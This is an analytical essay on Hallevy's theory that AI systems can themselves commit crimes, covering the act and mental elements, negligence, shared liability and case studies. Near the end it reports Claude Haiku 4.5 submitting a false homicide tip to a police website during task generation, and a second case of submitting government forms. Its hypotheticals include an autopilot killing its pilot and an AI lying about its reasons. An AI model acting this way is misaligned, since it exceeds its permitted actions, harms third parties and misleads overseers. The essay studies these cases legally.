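# Gabriel Hallevy's direct liability model: whether an AI system can itself commit a crime

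## Hallevy's claim and the criminal law it relies on

The direct liability model is a theory in criminal law that an artificial intelligence system can itself commit a crime and be liable for it. Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, proposed it in 2010. He argues that an offence consists of a prohibited act and a required state of mind, that anything that meets both requirements is an offender, and that some AI systems can meet both. Under his model, the system's liability is added to that of the people who built or used it and does not reduce theirs.

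*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out the direct liability model alongside two others that place liability on humans. The article appeared in the Akron Intellectual Property Journal, and the lawyer Müslüm Fincan later translated it into Turkish, with Hallevy's consent, as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (Hallevy, 2018). Hallevy uses "AI entity" to mean any AI system considered as a possible offender, whether a robot or software without a body.

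### The two elements of an offence

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into a factual part and a mental part. The factual part, or actus reus, is the prohibited act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty, together with any circumstances and results that the offence requires. The mental part is the mens rea. A shopper who walks out of a store with an unpaid coat has carried out the actus reus of theft, but if she forgot that the coat was over her arm, she lacked the mens rea and did not commit theft.

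Mens rea comes in levels, and Hallevy puts knowledge at the top. He defines it as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding that data, and he treats it as the same thing as awareness. For example, a man who buys a bicycle after the seller tells him it is stolen has knowledge that it is stolen. Some offences, though few in Hallevy's view, also require a specific intent, which is the purpose that a particular event will happen. Someone who climbs through a window to take jewellery has a specific intent to steal, while someone who climbs through it to get out of the rain does not.

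Negligence is a lower level of fault than knowledge. It means failing to be aware of a risk that a reasonable person would have recognised, as when a driver reading a text message doesn't notice a pedestrian on the crossing. Strict liability is the lowest level, where the prosecution can prove the offence without showing intent, knowledge or negligence. Speeding is such an offence in many places, so a driver with a broken speedometer still pays the fine. Wikipedia's *Mens rea* lists strict liability as the exception to a general rule that people who act without mental fault are not criminally liable. Many legal systems place recklessness, or knowingly running a risk, between knowledge and negligence, but it is not a separate level in Hallevy's 2010 list.

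### The claim that the two elements are enough

So far this is ordinary doctrine. Hallevy's theory adds the claim that an offender, whether a human, a corporation or an AI entity, has no further criterion to meet once both elements of the particular offence are present. Any other capabilities it has or lacks are irrelevant.

He illustrates this with a spider and a parrot. A spider can move, and therefore bite, but it cannot form mens rea, so its bite is not a crime. A parrot can repeat words it hears, but it cannot form the mental element of defamation.

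Hallevy cites as authority Joshua Dressler's criminal law casebook and the Model Penal Code, a template that American states can draw on for their own statutes. His premise is that the act and the guilty mind are jointly sufficient for liability, but the traditional maxim makes the guilty mind only a necessary condition. Wikipedia translates it as "the act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty". The spider and the parrot don't support his premise, because both lack mens rea and would escape liability whether the two elements are sufficient or merely necessary. Testing the premise would require something that had both elements but none of the other traits of a responsible person, and the only candidate offered is the AI entity itself. Critics who think that criminal liability also requires culpability, in the sense of being a fit object of blame, attack the theory on this point of sufficiency.

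Hallevy defines an AI entity separately from the conditions for its liability, using five attributes from a 1987 AI Magazine article by the AI researcher Roger Schank. An intelligent entity can communicate, and the easier it is to communicate with, the more intelligent it seems. A person can communicate with a dog, but not about relativity, and can discuss relativity with a small child only in terms the child understands. The entity also has some knowledge of itself. It knows about the outside world, learns about it and uses what it has learned. It acts to reach goals. Finally, it is creative, which for Hallevy means only that it tries something else when its first attempt fails. In his example, a fly trying to leave a room keeps hitting the same window, whereas an AI robot hits the window and then tries the door.

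Hallevy wrote that most AI entities have all five attributes by definition. That was a generous description of the machines of 2010. Part of his evidence was a November 2009 announcement at a supercomputing conference in Portland that IBM scientists and others had created an algorithm with the thinking abilities of a cat. Overestimating the machines does little direct damage to his theory, because the test for liability doesn't include the five attributes. Hallevy himself says that creativity is unnecessary, since courts also convict people who have very little of it.

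### Three models of liability

The first of the three models in the 2010 article is the "Perpetration-via-Another Liability Model". It treats the machine as an innocent agent, which a person uses to commit a crime but which cannot itself be guilty, like a young child whom an adult sends to steal. Hallevy imagines a programmer who writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night, when nobody is there. The robot sets the fire, but the programmer is the arsonist because the law attributes the robot's act to the programmer, who had the intent. A user can be liable in the same way. In Hallevy's view, an owner who orders a servant robot to attack anyone entering the house is no different from an owner who sets a dog on trespassers.

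Hallevy would use this model for older machines that lack advanced capabilities, and for advanced machines when the human does not rely on those capabilities. He thinks it no longer fits when an AI entity decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience.

Under the "Natural-Probable-Consequence Liability Model", the human neither planned the offence nor knew about it. In Hallevy's example, an autopilot is programmed to protect its mission. When the pilot sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back, the autopilot classes this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot by cutting off the air supply or firing the ejection seat. The programmer did not intend to kill anyone, but may still be liable if the death was a natural and probable consequence of the programming that a reasonable programmer would have foreseen.

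The "Direct Liability Model" drops the assumption that the machine depends on a particular programmer or user, and applies the two-element test to the machine itself. Hallevy considers the act easy to establish and the mental element the real legal difficulty. Hallevy also intends the models to be used in combination. For example, if one AI entity programs another to commit a crime, the second may be an innocent agent, while the first is directly liable as the perpetrator who acted through it.

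### The factory death of 1981

The autopilot story has the same plot as the real case that opens Hallevy's article. In 1981, he writes, an AI robot in a motorcycle factory killed a 37-year-old Japanese worker. The robot wrongly identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient way to remove it was to push him into a neighbouring machine. It struck him with its hydraulic arm, killing him instantly, and went back to work. Hallevy calls this a cold-blooded and premeditated killing and asks who should be held responsible. His source is a 2009 article on robot safety by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun.

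Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) repeat the story in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, naming the victim as Kenji Urada, who died at Kawasaki Heavy Industries. They quote the claim in Hallevy's 2013 book that the robot determined "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat", and they present it as fact.

Other accounts of the accident contain no such reasoning. An Economist article of June 2006, which a reader quoted in Slashdot's *The Question of Robot Safety*, says Urada climbed over a safety fence to do maintenance and, in his haste, failed to switch the robot off properly. The robot was "unable to sense him", and its arm kept working and accidentally pushed him into a grinding machine.

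Safety researchers wrote about such deaths much closer to the time, but they did not name victims or plants, so a case can be matched to Urada's only by its circumstances. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarises four Japanese deaths. In the first, a repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. This closely fits the Economist's version. In the third, a worker restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and it crushed him against a planer.

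This third death looks like one described in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a report from the Japanese Labour Ministry's institute for industrial safety. A worker switched off the link between a robot and a shaving machine, corrected a fault and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which had been on standby behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine. It's unclear which of these accidents was Urada's, or whether some of them are different versions of one event. This matters little for Hallevy's account, because the robot doesn't detect that a man is there in any of them, let alone judge him a threat.

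Engineering research from the period supports the same conclusion. Kawaguchi and colleagues argue that people will be safe around robots only once the robots can detect someone approaching and respond safely, which they present as a future goal. Sanderson and colleagues investigated a death in the United States in July 1984 involving a die-casting robot that lacked such detection. The robot, which ran a programmed 27-step cycle, pinned its operator against a steel post and kept pressing on his chest as its program drove it to complete the movement.

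Officials also blamed robot accidents on human error and malfunctions. When the International Labour Organization cited the 1981 death, it attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. Two years later, a Japanese Labour Ministry official attributed ten deaths in nine years to robots malfunctioning or people operating them incorrectly. Six died when robots made unexpected movements, such as turning left instead of right, according to *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, an Associated Press report in the same newspaper.

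These summaries are short, but they come from several independent bodies and agree on what kind of event it was. On Hallevy's own definition, a robot that could not sense Urada had no knowledge of him, so it could not have had the purpose of killing him and belongs in the same category as the spider. The legal argument could still hold without its opening example, since it concerns what would follow if a machine had the required mental states. But the case gives no evidence that any machine had them in 1981.

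### From the 2010 articles to the 2019 restatement

In 2010 Hallevy argued that society had reason to want criminal liability for machines. He found the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics contradictory, because a robot that may never injure a human is of little use to police when a suspect resists arrest. He wrote that society had already invented criminal law to deal with the same problem in humans.

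Hallevy also thought that applying criminal law to AI would make people less afraid of it. His companion note, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, traces most fear of AI robots to the fact that they are "not considered to be subject to the law". In the Akron article, he adds that people once feared corporations in a similar way, and that this fear shrank considerably because corporations are subject to criminal law. He asks in the same article why an AI entity that meets every element of an offence should be exempt.

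*When Robots Kill* (2013), which Hallevy wrote partly for readers outside the law, covered only homicide involving physical robots. Some of those who responded asked for a general version. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) extended the theory to all types of offence and all advanced AI systems, with or without bodies. The book also covers derivative liability, so an AI system might be an accomplice as well as a perpetrator.

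This version is the most ambitious, but Hallevy is at his most hesitant in its preface. "Perhaps, no criminal liability should be imposed on technological systems, at least yet," he writes, but unless the basic definitions of criminal law change, "this odd consequence is inevitable". He describes the 2010 articles in much the same way, as calling for "thinking and rethinking" the idea. That description is milder than their text supports, because in them he asks why a machine should be exempt and expects its liability to reassure the public, which amounts to a recommendation.

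To recommend punishing machines, Hallevy has to show that it would do some good. The 2015 claim, by contrast, is a conditional about existing law. A reader can accept it, find the result absurd, and want legislators to change the definitions, for instance by providing that only humans and corporations can commit offences. But the claim that liability is "inevitable" still depends on the premise that the two elements are enough. If criminal law already requires something more of an offender, legislators do not need to amend it to exclude machines.

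Hallevy (2019) returned to the three models in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*. The abstract places them "within the current definitions of criminal law", a claim he had qualified with "perhaps" in 2015. He also writes there that criminal law "is required to supply adequate solutions" for offences committed through AI systems, and direct liability is one of the three he offers.

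## How a machine could meet the act, knowledge and intent requirements

Hallevy thinks a machine can easily meet the act requirement, so he spends little time on it. On his account, an AI system that controls a mechanism acts whenever it moves the mechanism's parts, so a robot that swings its hydraulic arm and hits someone has carried out the actus reus of assault. He considers omissions even simpler, since the machine only has to do nothing when it has a duty to act.

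Omissions are harder than this suggests, because the actus reus of an omission includes a legal duty to act. In England, for example, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown normally commits no offence, while a lifeguard on duty may commit one, because the lifeguard has a legal duty to help. A robot lifeguard could commit the same offence only if the law gave that duty to the robot itself, and not just to the company running the pool. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, describe this as a thin form of legal personhood, in which an entity is a person under criminal law if legal norms give it duties and attach criminal sanctions to breaching them. Hallevy's example works only if machines have at least this much personhood.

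Criminal lawyers have long disagreed about whether an act has to be willed. Many think it does, so on their view a man who knocks someone over during an epileptic seizure has not acted. According to Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy's 2015 book dismisses this as a "mongrel requirement" from the past. Hallevy counts any outwardly visible performance as an act, whoever or whatever carries it out, so even very simple machines can act. Giannini notes that this is far from the dominant theory in Western criminal law.

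Lagioia and Sartor agree with Hallevy on this point. They accept that convulsions and sleepwalking can satisfy the actus reus, and say that the person escapes liability because the link between mind and behaviour is missing. For most crimes it makes no difference which view is right, since someone having a seizure lacks mens rea anyway. But it matters for strict liability offences, which have no mental element that would exclude unwilled movements.

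### Acts by software without a body

The act requirement cannot depend on moving parts alone, because Hallevy's definition of an AI entity includes software. In one of his examples, a program is designed to protect a computer from internet threats. A few days after activation, it determines that the best method is to enter websites it has classed as dangerous and destroy any software there that it recognises as a threat. Hallevy treats this as a computer offence, although the programmer never wanted it to happen.

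Lagioia and Sartor explain that this is plausible because what counts as an act depends on the offence, and some offences involve no obvious bodily movement. Possessing a firearm, for instance, is a state of affairs, and the physical act in a computer crime may consist only of sending electronic impulses. They conclude that a program can carry out an actus reus by erasing an electronic memory, just as a robot can by smashing an object.

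The main case is the Random Darknet Shopper, an online shopping bot that a group of artists launched in 2014. They programmed it to make one random purchase a week on a single deep-web marketplace, with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys, 200 cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills, which the artists exhibited in Zurich. The public prosecutor in St. Gallen confiscated the pills and the bot. Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case and returned the bot, reasoning that the public interest in the questions raised by the artwork justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs.

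Lagioia and Sartor find it clear that the bot carried out the purchase, but this seems less clear than the case of the hydraulic arm. An arm that hits someone does so regardless of who owns it, but a purchase is a legal transaction, and the bot was spending the artists' money on goods for their exhibition. It would be just as natural to say that the artists bought the pills using an unusual tool. Lagioia and Sartor allow for that description when they ask whether the users may have purchased the goods through the bot. For offences that consist of buying, selling or agreeing to something, a court would need to decide whether a machine can be a party to the deal before it could find that the machine had acted.

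### From processing data to knowing a fact

Hallevy defines knowledge as receiving factual data and understanding it. A machine's cameras, microphones and touch sensors receive data and pass it to a central processor, which analyses it. Hallevy considers this analysis parallel to human understanding because the human brain also analyses data from the eyes, ears and hands. He adds that advanced algorithms are designed to imitate human cognition and that the two processes are not very different.

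The 2015 book has the same two steps and describes the second as forming a usable general picture from the data. Giannini recounts its example of a robot guard that detects a movement or a sound, asks who is there and checks the answer against its memory, much as a human prison guard would. Hallevy thinks the robot meets the awareness requirement better than the human does, partly because it never falls asleep.

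Few people would deny that machines can receive data, but the comparison with the brain doesn't show that they understand it. Brains may understand things by analysing data without this being true of everything that analyses data. A supermarket till reads a barcode, looks up the product and displays "whisky", yet it would be odd to say that the till knows it is selling alcohol. The robot guard does much more than the till, but Hallevy doesn't say how much more a machine must do before it has knowledge.

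Charney makes a similar complaint in *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a 2015 review of *When Robots Kill*, writing that Hallevy never clearly summarises the minimum capabilities a machine needs. He calls the machines that qualify "strong AI" and leaves readers to piece together what the term means. Charney also objects that he discusses his framework as if it applied to existing technology, when the AI of the time was not advanced enough for the awareness and volition he describes.

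Lagioia and Sartor go some way towards filling this gap. They borrow a three-level account of "situation awareness" from research by Endsley and colleagues:

- Perception is picking up the relevant features of the environment.
- Comprehension is combining them with stored information and with the agent's goals.
- Projection is predicting what will happen next.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had all three abilities within chess: it registered the position of the pieces, evaluated it and worked through the likely replies to each move. Lagioia and Sartor accept that machines and humans process information differently, but they regard both methods as ways of implementing the same cognitive functions.

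They also say that a machine's internal state represents the belief that a situation exists if the system adopts the state because of that situation and the state then helps make the system behave as the situation requires. This is a real test, though perhaps an easy one. A till that stops for an age check whenever it reads "whisky" arguably passes it for the single fact that someone is buying whisky. But the till lacks most of the comprehension and projection that would connect that fact to anything else.

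The Random Darknet Shopper does badly on the same test. It read prices from web pages, but it chose its purchases at random, and there is no sign that the nature of the goods affected its behaviour. There is therefore little reason to say that it knew the pills were ecstasy, any more than a person who buys a sealed box at random knows that there are drugs inside. Lagioia and Sartor consider a variation in which a person deploys the bot intending or knowing that it will engage in criminal conduct, and the bot has no mens rea. They treat that bot as an innocent agent and the person as the perpetrator.

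Charney's point about the technology is much weaker now than it was in 2015. An AI agent built on a current language model could read the marketplace listing, identify the pills, explain that buying them is illegal, and change its plans as a result. By the functional standard that Lagioia and Sartor use, such an agent knows a good deal about what it is doing.

Her point about the missing minimum still stands, because people can disagree about what understanding involves even when they agree about what the machine can do. If understanding also requires conscious experience, good performance doesn't show that the machine understands. Hallevy treats knowledge and awareness as the same thing. This rarely causes trouble with human defendants, because people who understand what they are doing are normally conscious of it too. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's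 Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set a stricter requirement than Hallevy. They accept that AI entities can be criminally responsible, but only if they have self-awareness, self-consciousness and free will.

### Intent as having a goal

Hallevy's 2010 argument about intent is very short. For murder, the specific intent is the purpose that a particular person will die. In his view, an AI entity can have specific intent because it can have a purpose or be programmed to act towards a goal.

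The 2015 book is more careful and covers cognition and volition in separate sections. Cognition is awareness of the conduct, the circumstances and the possible results. Volition is the will that a result occur. In Hallevy's example of the difference, reported by Giannini, a person can intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. Intent is harder to prove than awareness because it concerns a result that may never occur, so Hallevy relies on a presumption that courts use for human defendants. If someone acts with awareness and foresees a result as highly probable, the court presumes that they intended it. Some AI systems can estimate the probability that an action will lead to a result, such as a won chess game or a death, and can choose to act on that estimate. Hallevy concludes that a court can presume intent in them as well.

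This use of the presumption is questionable. Courts use it to decide what a particular person intended, taking for granted that people can form intentions. Whether a machine can form them is the point in dispute, so the presumption can't settle it. Hallevy would need an independent reason to think that the machine has purposes, and for that he has to return to his claim about goals.

That claim doesn't fit well with Hallevy's first model of liability. The robot that burns down a factory at night has a programmed goal and acts to achieve it, so it has specific intent by the 2010 definition. Yet Hallevy treats this robot as an innocent agent with no mental attributes of its own. He could reply that the robot lacks knowledge, or that the programmer made no use of its advanced capabilities. Either reply would mean that a programmed goal alone does not make a machine an offender.

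A machine could intend a result even if someone else gave it the goal, just as a contract killer intends a death that a client ordered. Giannini describes a related argument by the legal scholar Ying Hu, responding to the objection that robots only act on principles their makers engineered. Hu asks whether the robot can make a significant choice, has access to the relevant information and has control over which option it takes. In her view, a robot that applies what it learned to new situations has some control of this kind. The comparison with the contract killer is imperfect, though, because the killer could have refused the job. A machine that executes whatever goal it receives is closer to the factory robot.

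Lagioia and Sartor have a better way to separate the programmer's goal from the machine's intention. They use the belief-desire-intention model, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work. Engineers have used it to design software agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, and desires are the outcomes it is trying to reach, which may conflict. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to after weighing its beliefs and desires. In their example, a user asks a bot to buy a music track at the lowest price it can find within 15 minutes. After searching, the bot believes a certain seller has the best price and intends to buy from that seller. The user supplied the goal but had no intention about that seller and may never have heard of it.

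Intentions of this second sort are much more common in machines now than they were in 2010. The American die-casting robot of 1984 repeated a fixed cycle of 27 steps. By late 2026, AI agents can take a general instruction, divide it into smaller tasks, try another approach when one fails and keep going through work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. The person who gave the instruction will not have chosen most of the intermediate steps. If one of those steps is a crime, the agent may be the only one that had anything resembling a purpose to carry it out. Hallevy was trying to describe this kind of case, but he had few real examples when he wrote.

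### What a workable test of intent would need

A court would still need to know which of the outcomes an agent causes are intended. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from English and American criminal law and asks what a definition of intent for machines would have to preserve. He doesn't argue that an algorithm can be a criminal under present law, since it lacks legal personhood. He uses the term "AI-crime", taken from Abbott and Sarch, for conduct by an algorithm that would be a crime if a person did it with the required mental state.

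Direct intent means aiming at a result, even an unpleasant or unlikely one. A patient who visits a dentist to have a tooth pulled intends to lose the tooth. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and if the law said otherwise, people could attempt crimes that were unlikely to succeed with impunity. A definition based on high probability, like the presumption Hallevy uses, would not cover this assassin.

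Oblique intent covers side effects. Ashton's example, which comes from the Law Commission for England and Wales, is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. English law can treat that knowledge as sufficient for murder. An exception applies when the person is trying to avoid the result. For example, a father might throw his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the child would otherwise die in the fire. He foresees the injury, but it would be wrong to say that he intends it, so a test for intent can't rely on foresight alone.

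Ashton also stresses that intent depends on what the defendant believed, even if the belief was false. In English law, a person who tries to murder someone already dead can be guilty of attempted murder. A court judging a machine would have to look at the machine's own model of the world, including its mistakes. This is difficult with some systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards through trial and error. "Model-free" versions can play games at a superhuman level, but they may never explicitly predict the results of their actions, which would leave a court no forecast to examine.

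Hallevy's single idea of a goal does not capture these distinctions. In his autopilot story, the system cuts off the pilot's air supply because the pilot is trying to abandon the mission. English courts treat the means to an end as directly intended, so if the autopilot was trying to disable the pilot in order to complete the mission, it directly intended to disable him. If it only predicted that he would die, its intent to kill was oblique. If it had no information that people need air, it had neither direct nor oblique intent to kill, even though the outcome and the goal of completing the mission were the same.

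Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to commit AI-crimes as side effects than by aiming at them, since they may pursue one outcome with little common sense. He adds that oblique intent should be easier to establish, because a court would not have to identify the algorithm's exact aim. Hallevy's definition of specific intent is least helpful for crimes committed as side effects, because it mentions only purposes.

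### Offences that require emotions

Hallevy anticipates the objection that machines have no feelings such as love, hatred or jealousy. He concedes that this may be true of technology at the start of the 21st century, but replies that few offences require any feeling, and most require only knowledge or a lower level of fault. He accepts that an AI entity could not be liable for an offence that requires an emotion it lacks, such as racism or hate crimes, but argues that it could be liable for any other offence.

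This is a mostly convincing reading of how offences are defined. A person can commit theft without feeling greedy, or murder without hating the victim. The exception may be narrower than Hallevy thinks. If a hate crime law requires only that the offender chose the victim because of race, a system that used race to select its targets might meet that requirement without feeling anything. It is a separate question whether liability requires some capacity for moral feeling even when the offence's definition doesn't mention one.

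### Reading a machine's intentions

Lagioia and Sartor compare two versions of a case in which a medical robot gives a patient a drug and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. In one, the robot followed the normal protocol and had no information about the allergy. In the other, it knew of the allergy and chose the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of expensive treatment. The outward act could be identical, so the prosecution would need evidence of what was happening inside the machine.

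Jurors have to infer a human defendant's intent from what the person did and said. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton argues that algorithms, by contrast, can be "peered into", so a court with access to the system could observe the probability it assigned to a result.

An investigator can realistically look for intent inside software with labelled parts, such as a belief-desire-intention agent, which stores its beliefs, goals and plans separately. Lagioia and Sartor are more cautious about deep neural networks, where the relevant state may be impossible to detect or may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. An investigator could also ask the system for its reasons, but they point out that it might lie if the truth would interfere with its objectives. The remaining option is to infer intent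 from behaviour, as courts do with humans.

Current language models are neural networks, and researchers can only partly interpret them. Some methods translate part of a model's internal activity into ordinary text, but the translation is incomplete and can be wrong.

A prosecutor could perhaps use such a translation to support other evidence, such as an agent's written plans and the record of its actions. On its own, it would be a weak basis for proving beyond reasonable doubt that a model had a particular purpose. Ashton expected a machine's intent to be easier to observe than a person's, but so far this has been true only of systems designed to be interpretable.

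## Negligence, strict liability and sharing liability with humans

A prosecutor does not have to prove a machine's purpose if the offence requires only negligence or is one of strict liability. In his 2015 book, Hallevy discusses negligence and strict liability separately, considering for each the AI system's direct liability, indirect liability, and how the two combine.

This does not make every machine that causes an accident an offender. In 2010 Hallevy described negligence as neglecting to know something, which means only something capable of awareness can be negligent. The Japanese factory robot could not sense people, so its failure to notice Urada was not negligent.

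Civil law treats negligence differently. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, quotes a standard handbook of American tort law, according to which "conduct is everything" in negligence and a bad state of mind is neither necessary nor sufficient. Under this test, a judge could find a car's driving negligent without asking whether the car was capable of awareness. Hallevy can't use this test because he treats negligence as a level of mens rea.

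Hallevy requires the same capacity for strict liability offences, even though the prosecution does not have to prove any mental state. Kingston's summary of the innocent agent model notes that a child or an animal is an innocent agent for these offences too, because it lacks the capacity to form mens rea. Without this condition, strict liability would apply far too widely. For example, an old cruise control that holds a car at 80 miles an hour where the limit is 70 would be guilty of speeding, even though it has no information about speed limits and no means of getting any.

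### What a reasonable AI would notice

To decide whether a machine was negligent, a court would need a standard to compare it with. It could use the reasonable person, but humans and machines notice different things. A car with cameras on every side may detect a cyclist whom no human driver could have seen. But Kingston pointed out that human drivers know to slow down outside a school at the end of the day, because children may run out from behind parked cars. He thought an automated car would need a programmed rule for this.

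The other possible standard is a typical AI system of the same kind. If no comparable car recognised the danger outside the school, none of them would be negligent, even if the danger was obvious to a parent on the pavement. The standard would also rise with each new generation, so the same car could later count as negligent because other cars had improved.

Both standards have the problem that a machine's abilities depend on its developer. If a car fails to recognise children in fog because its developer trained it only on sunny roads, the developer is the natural one to blame. A less capable car may also be harder to convict, because Hallevy's definition requires that the car was capable of the awareness it lacked.

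Negligence fits a machine better when the machine had an ability and did not use it. Suppose an AI agent usually checks whether a database is a test copy before deleting it, but skips the check once. A court could compare what the agent did that time with what it usually does, and would not need a theory of the reasonable machine.

None of this settles whether a human was negligent, which is the question legislators have mostly tried to answer. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, study automated vehicles and describe cases in which awareness, foreseeability and risk taking fail to identify a liable human. Anyone who switches on a self-driving system knows that it might crash, since all driving involves some risk. It is unclear whether that general knowledge is enough for negligence, or whether the driver should have foreseen the specific accident. The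 first standard would put almost every user at fault for almost every crash, while the second would put hardly any user at fault, because even the developer may be unable to predict how the system will react. Even if a reasonable car would have seen a pedestrian, that doesn't show that the person inside should have expected the car to fail to see him.

Giannini and Kwik also reject a requirement for constant human supervision. They argue that it conflicts with what is known about human cognition and often removes the benefit of automating the task. The approaches they compare, from Singapore, France and the UK, draw clear lines between liability and immunity, and include new offences for producers where users are misled about how a system works.

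### Speeding as the easiest case

Kingston thinks direct liability is most plausible for strict liability offences. He considers it "much harder" to assign mens rea to a machine, but he thinks the law may well hold the driving program criminally liable if a self-driving car breaks the speed limit. The prosecutor would need to prove only that the car exceeded the limit.

Strict liability still requires an offender capable of awareness. A modern self-driving system detects speed signs, tracks its own speed and adjusts its speed to the limit. By the functional standard that Lagioia and Sartor use, it can know that it is speeding, so it is a possible offender. But in most cases the prosecutor could then also prove that it did know. Strict liability would make a difference only when a capable system was unaware that it was speeding, for instance because snow had covered the sign.

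Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this situation without making the software a defendant. It gives the person in the driving seat immunity for how the car drives itself, and it lets a regulator fine the company responsible for the system.

### How humans and machines share liability

In Hallevy's account, a programmer or user who is liable under any of his three models remains fully liable when the AI system is liable too. The system can be liable even if no guilty human is found. The same is already true of human offenders. If two people rob a shop together, each is guilty of the whole robbery, and a court can convict one even if the police never find the other.

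The machine can also be a joint offender with a human, or an accomplice who helps or encourages the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a case that resembles encouragement. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin whose purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and that this was "very wise". Chail later entered royal grounds with a crossbow. English law requires very little encouragement. In one case, the court accepted that saying "oh goody" to a man who announces a planned murder would be enough.

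Krook thinks a human who had sent the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty. But an accomplice must also intend to assist or encourage the crime. If a companion chatbot approves of almost anything its user proposes, its approval of one plan is poor evidence of that intention.

If one AI system programs another to commit a crime, and the second is advanced enough to meet the elements of the crime itself, Hallevy would hold both liable, along with any human involved earlier who meets the conditions of one of his liability models.

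In Hallevy's example of an autopilot that kills its pilot, the programmer planned no crime but failed to include any restriction protecting human life. Hallevy treats this failure as pure negligence, so the programmer is liable for negligent homicide, if the legal system has that offence, and for nothing more serious. The autopilot is not liable if it is an innocent agent. Otherwise it is directly liable as well, and if it intended the death, it could be guilty of murder, a more serious offence than the programmer's.

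Hallevy thinks a negligence offence would be too lenient for a programmer who deliberately set a crime in motion. In his example, someone programs a robot to rob a bank, but not to kill anyone, and the robot kills a person who resists. He would hold the programmer liable for the robbery, and also for the killing as an offence requiring knowledge or intent, although the programmer never planned to kill anyone. The robot is liable too, unless it is an innocent agent.

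Hallevy bases this result on a rule about human accomplices that makes someone who joins a criminal plan liable for further crimes that are its natural and probable consequence. Kingston notes that the accomplice must have known a criminal scheme was under way. The person who programmed the bank robber knew this, but the person who programmed the autopilot did not.

Not every country would accept the rule. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an associate's further crime is evidence of an intention to assist it, but not a substitute for that intention. Krook still relies on the older English test, which required only foreseeing the crime as a possibility. After *Jogee*, an English court would be more likely to convict the bank robot's programmer of manslaughter than of murder.

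### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident from July 2026 shows how Hallevy's tests might apply to a current AI system. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Claude filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

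This applies Hallevy's tests to a charge that no one has brought. Pennsylvania's false-reports statute makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A more serious version requires knowingly giving false information with intent to implicate another person.

On Hallevy's account, Claude carried out the act by submitting the form. The offence consists of a communication, so it doesn't matter that Claude has no body or whether the police believed the tip.

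The mental element is less clear. It requires that Claude knew it had no information about the murder, which seems likely if it was only inventing an example, and that it knew it was sending the message to the police. A model instructed to produce examples might treat the page as practice material, and someone who thinks she is filling in a dummy form does not knowingly mislead anyone. The best evidence would be any reasoning the model wrote at the time and its conduct on other pages.

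| Possible defendant | Act to prove | Mental element to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It submitted the tip | It knew that it had no information and that it was addressing the police | Showing what it took the page to be; the statute applies to "a person" |
| Anthropic | People acting for the company submitted the tip through the model | Someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knew that the model would send the police a false tip | The instruction was general and the pages were random |
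| Staff who set the task | They used the model to submit the tip | They knew that it would send the police a false tip | They may not have known that a police site would come up |

On these facts, the humans probably did not commit the offence, because it requires knowledge and careless testing would not be enough. Under Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model, staff who planned no crime could be liable only for an offence of negligence, and the statute has no negligent version. The delay in telling the police was not a false report either.

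Anderson adds that Anthropic disclosed a separate incident in which its model submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before that step. Repeated incidents make the next one easier to foresee, but that would help a prosecutor only if negligence were enough for the offence.

If Hallevy is right about machines, Claude may be the only offender; otherwise, there may be none. Having no offender is not obviously a defect in the law, because a human who sends the police a false tip by mistake doesn't commit this offence either.

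### Whether humans can hide behind the machine

One worry about direct liability is that it would give humans something else to blame. Hallevy's rule addresses the legal part of this worry, because convicting Claude would not remove any liability Anthropic had. But the rule cannot create a case against Anthropic where there was none, and it does not control what a jury believes.

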